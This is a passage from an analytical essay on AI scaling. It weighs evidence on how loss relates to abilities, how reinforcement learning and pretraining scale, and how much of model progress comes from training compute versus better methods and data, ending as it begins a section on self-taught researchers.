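A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in a particular ability, because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are either easy or impossible to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on arithmetic, and a larger model raises the probability of the right digit from 10% to 90%. The model has gone from useless at arithmetic to fairly good at it, but the average loss falls by only ln 9 divided by 1,000, or about 0.0022. That is 4% of the fall from 1.974 to 1.921 produced by the first tenfold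 increase in the table.

Tasks with many steps magnify small improvements further. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one error spoils the answer, it completes *k* steps with probability *p*^*k*:

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

If a model's success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, its chance of completing a fifty-step task rises from about 8% to about 61%, assuming errors are independent. Real errors are not independent, and models can notice and repair some of them, but the pattern helps explain why time horizons can grow quickly while loss falls slowly.

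Researchers disagree about what sudden jumps in test scores mean. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and called these abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness came mostly from the scoring. They argued that a model can improve gradually while its score jumps, if the grader accepts only a perfect answer. If the grader gives credit for each correct step, the score rises smoothly.

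There is reason to think that models sometimes gain abilities abruptly. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), describes how a network might learn addition. It can store tens of thousands of memorised sums in the space a general procedure for adding would need, so with little data, memorising is the more compact way to lower the loss. But there are about eight billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and with enough varied examples, the list of memorised sums grows too large. The general procedure then becomes the simplest way to predict the data, and the network can also add numbers it has never seen.

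Schaeffer's argument shows that a jump in a score does not prove a sudden change in the model. It does much less to show that the gains are unimportant, because a single error can invalidate a proof or stop a program from running. Developers can predict a larger model's loss quite well, but they still cannot predict which tasks it will be able to do. OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code, and the figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

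### The Bitter Lesson

The belief that scale matters most is older than large language models. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use a lot of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. His argument has several parts, and people can accept one without accepting the rest.

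Sutton's argument starts from the cost of computation, which he expected to keep falling exponentially. Critics objected at the time that chips were no longer improving as they used to. This has mattered less for frontier training than it might have, because about three quarters of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. The argument depends only on more computation becoming available, for whatever reason. But spending can stop in a way that a steady technical trend would not, so continued growth in computation now depends partly on investors.

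Sutton argues that because computing power seems roughly fixed over the few years a project lasts, researchers try to get ahead by writing human knowledge into the program. This works at first, but later the hand-built parts stop improving and get in the way of methods that could use more computation. The methods that do keep improving are search, which examines many possible moves or answers, and learning from data. Sutton says this happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

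Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the winning systems contain plenty of human knowledge. In convolutional networks for image recognition, such as AlexNet, people built in the fact that an object remains the same object wherever it appears in the picture. A network that had to learn this from examples would need far more computation. Brooks was right about AlexNet, but later work partly supported Sutton. Gwern lists image models with less of this built-in structure, such as the Vision Transformer, that competed with the best specialised designs once they were large and had enough data. Built-in knowledge seems to help most when computation is scarce. Someone still had to invent the transformer, though, and Sutton's lesson is about which inventions to look for.

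A harder objection is that chess, Go, speech and vision were chosen as examples after search and learning had already succeeded in them, and someone choosing that way would have no reason to list the fields where they had not. Sutton's history therefore cannot answer the question the economist Brad DeLong (2025) asks in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, which is how far the class of suitable problems extends. The best reply comes from predictions made in advance. Kaplan's team published their curves in January 2020, and four months later the loss of GPT-3, which was trained with far more compute, was close to what the curves predicted. However, this result covers only loss on text, not other areas such as robotics.

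### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern took GPT-3 as evidence for a bolder claim, the scaling hypothesis, which holds that general intelligence needs only simple networks, simple learning rules and varied experience at a much larger scale. GPT-3 used a design from 2018 that experts knew to be flawed, and its developers had trained it only to predict the next token. Yet given a few examples in the prompt, it could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, with no further training, an ability no one had built in. Gwern applied the explanation given above for addition more widely, arguing that text from the whole internet contains so many kinds of problem that a large enough network does better by learning general procedures than by memorising. Gwern also argued that still larger models should learn more of these procedures, since the loss was still falling as predicted.

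In 2020 the most common objection to scaling up was cost. Training GPT-3 was then estimated to have cost around five million dollars, and many researchers thought it absurd to spend a hundred times more. Gwern replied in an essay that this was little compared with what governments and companies spend on big scientific projects, and that it is easier to make something efficient once it exists. Companies have since spent the money, going further than Gwern had expected. In the same essay, Gwern had judged it unlikely that GPT-3 would set off an arms race. Two years later, Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the consensus when GPT-3 was released was that the paper was disappointing.

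The supply of data is a harder problem. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs a model of two trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. When compute grows fivefold a year, the amount of text required more than doubles each year, but the amount people write does not. A bigger model can make up for a shortage of data only up to a point. With the constants above, a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens can't get below a loss of 1.892 however large it is, while the 700-billion-parameter model in the table, with ten times the data, reaches 1.886.

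One reply is that developers can get more out of the text they have by selecting and cleaning it. In small experiments reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found that switching from 2019 data to the better data of 2025 helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute. The other reply is that models can produce their own training material by attempting tasks that a computer can check. This method has been very successful, but it weakens the strong form of the hypothesis because it adds a different kind of training to the prediction of text.

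### Scaling reinforcement learning and answering time

With more compute for reinforcement learning, a model can make more attempts at its tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) looked for a scaling law for this stage. Its experiments set aside 1,000 problems and, every 100 training steps, let the model try each of them 16 times. A power law fitted the results less reliably than an S-shaped curve, which *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes as

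*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R* is the share of attempts that succeed and *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. *R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling it approaches, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and *B* is the steepness of the rise. If a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and *B* is 1, it reaches 40% at *C*mid, 56% with ten times as much compute and 59.6% with a hundred times as much. With enough compute, a method that only speeds up learning therefore loses its advantage, while one that raises *A* keeps it.

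Most training runs end well before the ceiling, and there a simpler rule fits about as well: each doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, both rules fit known results almost perfectly. In mathematics, however, they predicted new results reliably only up to twice the compute used for fitting, and results in coding and planning were more erratic. Pre-training laws have held over ranges of a million-fold and more, but there is no comparable evidence yet of how far reinforcement learning will scale.

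Developers can also use more computation when a model answers a question. The simplest way is to have the model try repeatedly. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. Repeated attempts help only if something can pick out the right answer, such as a test for a program or a checker for a proof. Reasoning models make better use of the extra computation because they can try several approaches and correct mistakes within one long answer. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell how much of their advantage comes from training and how much from longer answers.

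Together the two have had a large effect. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared pre-training loss with scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. (Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study of scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.) The Japanese news site that published *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists the figures for four OpenAI models:

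| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had a larger pre-training run than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 gained 22 points with practically no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Before reasoning models, the frontier took more than three years to rise that far. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss as one another, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

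Large-scale reinforcement learning is the best explanation for the faster progress since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the speedup roughly coincided with developers' turn to reinforcement learning. In a 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist adds that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. This is what one would expect if each company sped up when it began using reinforcement learning on a large scale. AI assistance with research could also explain Anthropic's change, but not OpenAI's, because the AI agents of 2024 were too weak.

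If this is right, part of the acceleration may be temporary. A company that spends 1% as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training can increase that spending a hundredfold while only doubling its total budget. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the whole budget. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* therefore argues that reinforcement learning's catching up with pre-training would bring METR's trend forward by less than a year. The effect has been larger on the ECI, where the steeper trend rises 8 points a year faster than the older one. By June 2026 the gap between them was about 14 points, or more than two years' progress at the old pace.

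### Have returns from pre-training weakened?

OpenAI's pre-training progress sped up in early 2026, after it had seemed to stall between 2023 and 2025. The company's pre-training loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and Mowshowitz infers that its progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training, except for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss figures in November 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026).

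The flat stretch could mean that larger training runs brought little, or that OpenAI did not carry out many. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues for the second explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had trouble scaling up pre-training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, once OpenAI solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements together and use computing power that had been available all along. This fits the dates well, and GPT-4.5 shows that a larger run did lower the loss even during the flat years. But the published chart plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which is needed to calculate the return on a tenfold increase in compute.

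The measurements also have problems. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it used a small amount of test data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and the average loss rises by about 0.05, which is as much as OpenAI's models improved in two years. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, its models improved more during the flat period than the chart shows, and the later acceleration was less sharp than it looks.

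The ECI also did not speed up in step with the loss in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so a model with a much lower loss may not gain as much from long reasoning as its predecessors did.

The claim that pre-training no longer improves models looks wrong. Anthropic's unreleased model of November 2026 showed a large fall in loss and was clearly more capable than the company's best public model, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Pachocki (2026) goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describing most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pre-training creates. The results for o3 suggest, however, that these techniques can matter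 more than pre-training for a year or two at a time.

Loss can also fall without more compute. In the same report, Sam McCandlish, Kaplan's co-author in 2020 and now chief architect at Anthropic, discloses that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a weaker model from 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Scaling up cannot explain how a better model took less compute to train, so better methods and data must have made up the difference.

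## Better methods and better data: how much they add to computing power

Researchers can count chips and look up their prices, but they have to infer software progress from the models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an early measurement by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Estimates for language models are mostly higher and vary far more.

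### Tracking a fixed score

The most direct method is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and measure how fast the requirement falls. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this for a dozen levels of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Five of the results show how much they vary:

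| Score | Models that set a record for efficiency | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2-fold |

The median over all levels is 16-fold a year, and the average is 57-fold when each level is weighted by how reliable Scher judges it to be. With only a few models per level, one odd pair can badly distort the estimate. Anson Ho, a researcher who has worked on several of these estimates, gives an extreme case in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the training compute. If compute needs fell fivefold every month, they would fall by a factor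 of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

Scher's method measures how fast other developers can match an existing score using little computing power. This catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know the goal is possible and can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a small model trains on the outputs of a large one, called its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so part of the apparent saving is computation that someone else did. Scher's method also can't show what the leader would have achieved with the same chips and older methods.

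It is harder to tell whether other biases raise or lower the estimate. Later models may fit the benchmarks better without being more capable in general, and reasoning models move some of the computation from training to answering, which makes progress look too fast. But most companies don't disclose their training compute, so the first model known to reach a score may not be the first that did. Critics suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Without them the weighted average falls to 44-fold and the median stays at 16-fold, so they were not the main cause of the high estimate.

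### Fitting one equation to many models

The alternative is to fit a single equation to many models at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this with more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. The equation was a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of data counted for more as the years passed. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. The 90% interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months.

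Their equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this assumption can bias the estimates. A company with better methods than its rivals may already be ahead with a modest amount of data, and so have little reason to collect more. A regression that doesn't account for the quality of its methods will then underestimate the effect of data and overestimate how much models improve with time. If the companies with the best methods also have the most data, the regression will overestimate the effect of data and underestimate the improvement over time.

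Experiments that hold methods fixed give an exponent for data of about 0.37, while Ho's team estimated 0.04 from their historical sample. Because progress is estimated by dividing by this exponent, Whitfill calculates that the estimate could be about nine times too high. If that error applied to the whole growth rate, 2.8-fold a year would become 12% a year. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for other reasons, and Ho's team attribute the difference to the size of the models in their sample. But the bias can be large. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, a moderate correlation between data and hidden quality changed the estimate to 93% or 16.5%, depending on the direction of the correlation.

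Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided part of this problem by estimating separately how much compute helps. They used the capability scale behind the ECI and the equation

capability = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. Models from the same family share nearly the same methods and data, so the differences between small and large versions reveal *k*. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. With *k* known, the rest of the rise in capability must come from *b*, which grew by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The yearly saving in compute is then

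exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on *k*. The lower *k* is, the less extra compute adds to capability, so the more of the observed improvement must have come from better methods. Estimating *k* from Llama 2 alone gives 0.20, which implies fourfold progress a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12, which implies about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Each family has only four models, which is very little evidence for estimating a number that can change the result fivefold.

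### A tenfold best guess

The error bars on published estimates for pre-training range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. All the estimates rely on past models, whose training compute is often a guess, and benchmarks rarely stay useful long enough to show a trend. The estimates also capture improvements in post-training poorly, because companies publish little about how much compute post-training uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a narrower range of two- to sixfold a year, citing research from 2024.

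Ho's best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This is higher than most estimates for pre-training, partly because reasoning models alone brought roughly a tenfold gain on some benchmarks. Ho calls the evidence "shoddy", and the post gives a personal view rather than an official Epoch AI estimate.

Still, very slow progress is hard to reconcile with individual cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Ho calculates that this implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. A several-fold yearly gain therefore looks reasonable, but the data aren't good enough to tell threefold from tenfold.

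### Methods that help more at larger scale

If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have used compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet both models are transformers, in which each token can draw directly on all the tokens before it. The older LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed record of what came before. DeepSeek-V3 has many refinements, but it is hard to see how they could together produce a millionfold gain.

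To find the source of the gains, Gundlach and colleagues replaced newer components of a small transformer one at a time with older ones, a method called ablation, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, but the measured advantage of all the improvements combined was 7.9-fold. Several of them seem to solve the same problem, so each adds less when the others are already present.

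They then trained LSTMs, modern transformers and transformers without the main refinements made since 2017, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The modern transformer's lead over the stripped-down one hardly changed with scale, but its lead over the LSTM grew quickly. In the first version of the study, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶. In the revised version, these figures are 7.9 and 29.

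Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they arrive at a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012:

- The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 352-fold.
- The change from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance between parameters and data accounts for another 3.7-fold.
- Everything else they included adds only 2.6-fold.

On a logarithmic scale, the first two inventions make up 88% of the gain. Both help more in larger models, so much of the apparent stream of inventions could be the growing benefit of these two as developers built larger models.

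The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates the accounting problem in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as models became larger, a historical regression would show tenfold software progress after 2018, although nobody had improved the software. Gundlach and colleagues similarly show that measured progress depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs as compute grows, but they show no progress relative to ordinary transformers because that advantage stays at a factor of two.

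The main weakness is the extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the largest budgets of interest are at least a million times that. In the first version's figures, the gap grew about fourfold while compute grew thirtyfold. At that rate, it would reach about 14,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. A rate 25% lower would give about 2,800-fold, and a rate 25% higher about 65,000-fold. Small experiments can't measure the rate that precisely, and the relation may not hold so far beyond them.

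LSTMs may also look worse than they are. Researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers at scale but have little such experience with LSTMs, so better settings could narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their conclusion about the two large changes holds even if the difference between the exponents is off by 25%. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, provides independent support for the direction of the result, reporting that three improvements that work at any size reduced the computing needed for a model with 165 million parameters by a combined factor of 3.5. Published estimates of the transformer's saving at large scale range from a factor of 10 to a factor of 50.

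### The case for better data

Better data can explain why models have improved in periods when training compute barely grew, which scale-dependence can't easily explain. Developers have moved from loosely filtered web pages to text that they select, rewrite or generate for the tasks they care about. They also buy large amounts of material from experts. Ho notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on practice environments for reinforcement learning. This spending shows that companies value better data, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves them.

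Patel and Han ran the most direct test. They chose seven publicly documented training recipes and seven public collections of text, one of each for every stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. The data runs from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

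Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold, measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP, while the newest recipe improved it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data supplied about two thirds of the gain. The two gains overlap, so they can't simply be multiplied, which would give 44-fold. Used together, the 2025 recipe and data improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

Newer data was not always better. Models trained on The Pile, a large mixture that includes scientific papers, program code and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests measure knowledge of ordinary English prose. A test of programming or law might well have ranked them differently. Data therefore counts as better partly because it matches the test more closely.

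The result may not carry over to frontier models. Poor text takes up part of a small model's limited capacity, whereas a large model can tolerate more noise and may have too little text left after strict filtering. The experiment also understates the value of newer recipes, because many of the changes since 2019 prevent failures that are common in very large training runs but rare in small ones. Patel and Han consider preventing these failures the main contribution of the newer recipes. They did not test text written by experts or generated by models, so their study may also miss some of the largest gains from data.

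Part of the disagreement with Gundlach comes from the choice of measure. Gundlach's team measured loss on a fixed kind of text, which captures little of the benefit of better data. They cite a comparison in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while one newer collection was claimed to give a tenfold gain. Well-chosen data can improve results on exams and practical tasks more than it improves average loss.

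Nanochat, a small model from a hobbyist project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives a rough check on the total. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a drop of about 600-fold. Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning methods by 5, more efficient use of the hardware by 2.5, and better data by 8. Only the methods and the data reduce the number of FLOP needed, together by 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year, the same rate as for AlexNet. The 600-fold total is more solid than this split, and it suggests that efficiency has improved by less than tenfold a year for small models.

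### The MIT estimate for frontier models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, reach a more confident conclusion in favour of compute. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, for 809 models that appeared between October 2022 and March 2025. Then they fitted the equation

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀ *c* + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

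Here *y* is the score, corrected for guessing, and *c* is training compute. The left-hand side is the score in log-odds, a scale on which 50% is 0, 73% is about 1 and 88% is about 2. The term *δ* is the effect of the period in which the model appeared, representing progress shared by all developers. The term *ν* is the effect of the company, the "secret sauce" of the title, and *ε* is what the other terms leave unexplained for the individual model.

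Tenfold more compute raised the log-odds by 0.789. With the same compute, and after allowing for differences between companies, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) had log-odds 0.692 higher than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would have needed 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5 times as much. Over the roughly 20 months between the middles of the two periods, this is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the older estimate by Ho's team. Oddly, the whole gain appears between the first and second periods.

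Compute efficiency differs even more between companies than between periods. Microsoft's models needed about 60 times less compute than small developers' models to reach the same score, and DeepSeek's needed 2.3 times less. Microsoft's Phi models train heavily on synthetic text, so some of that advantage may come from the compute used for the models that wrote the text. Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After adjusting for company and date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

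The authors attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. They compare the best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, GPT-4.5. The corrected score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. In their breakdown, more compute added 2.9, which is more than the entire rise. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between companies added 0.3, while the effects of the individual models took away 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 was relative to Meta's.

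That result depends on frontier compute having grown nearly 5,000-fold in two years, whereas at the usual fivefold a year it would have grown only 25-fold. The starting point is too low because the best model in the sample for the first period is Llama 2, so the original GPT-4 is evidently missing. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, within that period, and was far ahead of Llama 2. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) refers to GPT-4's record run at the top of the ECI. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 26 times as much as Llama 2.

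The end point is probably too high. The MIT team took its figures for GPT-4.5 from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates for models whose details are undisclosed. Those figures imply 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 6.4 × 10²⁵, about 60 times less. That estimate is imprecise, but in Epoch AI's data the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, that of Grok 4, used only about an eighth of the computation that the MIT team assumes for GPT-4.5.

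One can put other models into the same equation and keep its estimates for compute and shared progress:

| Comparison | Growth in compute | Gain from compute | Gain from shared progress | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, as in the study | 5,000-fold | 2.9 | 0.7 | 81% |
| GPT-4 to Grok-3, Epoch AI's figures | 22-fold | 1.1 | 0.7 | 60% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's figures | 3-fold | 0.4 | 0.7 | 36% |

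The comparison with Grok-3 is the most reliable of the three because Epoch AI bases that estimate on the hardware and the length of the run. Its 22-fold growth also fits the general trend. However, the comparison still assumes that compute helps large models as much as small ones. When Mertens and colleagues fitted only the larger half of the models from major developers, tenfold more compute raised the log-odds by 0.467, and shared progress added 0.799. With those values, compute's share falls to 44%. That fit uses only 61 models, so the 44% is no better an estimate than the 60%, but it is a reason to treat the 60% with caution.

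In a second version of the analysis, which leaves out the figures from LifeArchitect.ai, compute is still the largest contributor. The last model in that version is DeepSeek-V3, with 10^25.8 FLOP. This figure seems to count all 671 billion of the model's parameters, although DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only a small fraction of them for each token. In the comments on Scher's post, one reader quotes an Epoch AI estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a later version of the same model, about a seventeenth of that figure. With the Epoch AI estimate, compute grew less than fivefold from Llama 2 and added about 0.5 to the log-odds, compared with 0.7 from shared progress. So the second analysis does not support the claim of 80–90% either.

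The study is more convincing about models below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a corrected score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and shared progress and company methods contributed about equally. The study provides little evidence about the faster progress since 2024 because it leaves out reasoning models.

### Dividing the credit

We can also use logarithms to divide the growth in effective compute between training compute and efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, training compute accounts for ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3), or 59%, of the growth. The last two columns show the results of the counterfactual test for a capability that took two years to arrive.

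| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Compute's share | Delay if methods and data had stood still | Delay if compute had stood still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 70% | 0.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 59% | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 41% | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |

Software progress contributes as much as training compute if it is also fivefold a year, which is well within the plausible range, so the available estimates can't show which matters more. For 2012 to 2023, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the 2024 study, put the contribution of algorithms at roughly half that of compute. In the table above, chips' better value for money accounts for only 10% to 17% of the growth in effective compute, because it supplied only about a quarter of the growth in training compute.

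These shares assume that each input would have had the same effect without the other. In the LSTM experiments that assumption is false, so the shares depend on which input changes first. Suppose a developer replaces an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP by a transformer trained with 30 times as much. With the revised figures, effective compute in LSTM terms rises 30 × 29, or 870-fold. If the developer scales up first, compute accounts for a factor of 30, half of the logarithmic gain. If the developer changes the design first, the new design accounts for a factor of 7.9 and compute for the remaining factor of 110, or 69% of the logarithmic gain. The final model is the same either way, and the data give no reason to prefer one order over the other.

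The delays in the last column are probably too short, because researchers also need compute to find better methods. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good in small models but fail in large ones. Researchers can tell which ones will fail only by running large experiments. With less compute, developers would also have had less use for methods that help only at scale.

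Growth in computing power has also depended on better methods. Developers could not have used today's clusters with the methods of 2019, because training would have become unstable or run out of memory. Better methods also make each training run more valuable, and companies have responded by spending more on training, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, observes in a passage that Josephson quotes. The estimated delays if methods had been frozen are therefore probably too short as well.

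Some gains may also be counted twice. Byrnes imagines a company that buys more chips but can then use only 40% of their peak speed, down from 60%, because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. If engineers restore the figure to 60%, the company might call this a 1.5-fold improvement in its methods. But anyone who calculates training compute from the number of chips and a utilisation of 60% has already counted that gain. Byrnes suspects that such double counting inflates Amodei's estimate that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, though Amodei has seen far more of the relevant data.

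The effects of compute and other inputs are easier to separate when capability rises while compute stays level, and GPT-5 is close to such a case. According to Epoch AI, it took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. The frontier normally takes about a year to rise that far, but GPT-5 came out six months after GPT-4.5. Earlier compute may still have helped, as Ho sees some chance that o3, the reasoning model OpenAI released between the two, was trained partly on GPT-4.5's outputs.

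## Self-taught participants and the open resources they learn from

Some of the people who develop better methods and data for AI certainly taught themselves. The popular account is that many did, but the usual surveys count both a teenager with a laptop and a physicist with a doctorate as "self-taught".

What matters for the argument is where someone learned machine learning. A self-taught participant is therefore someone who learned it mainly outside a degree in it, whatever other degrees they hold. People attach the word to four groups, which partly overlap:

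- People without a doctorate. Many of them studied machine learning for a bachelor's or master's degree, so they are not self-taught at all.
- People with a doctorate in another field. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study of scaling laws, wrote his thesis in theoretical physics and turned to machine learning later. He came with years of research training and more mathematics than most machine learning papers use.
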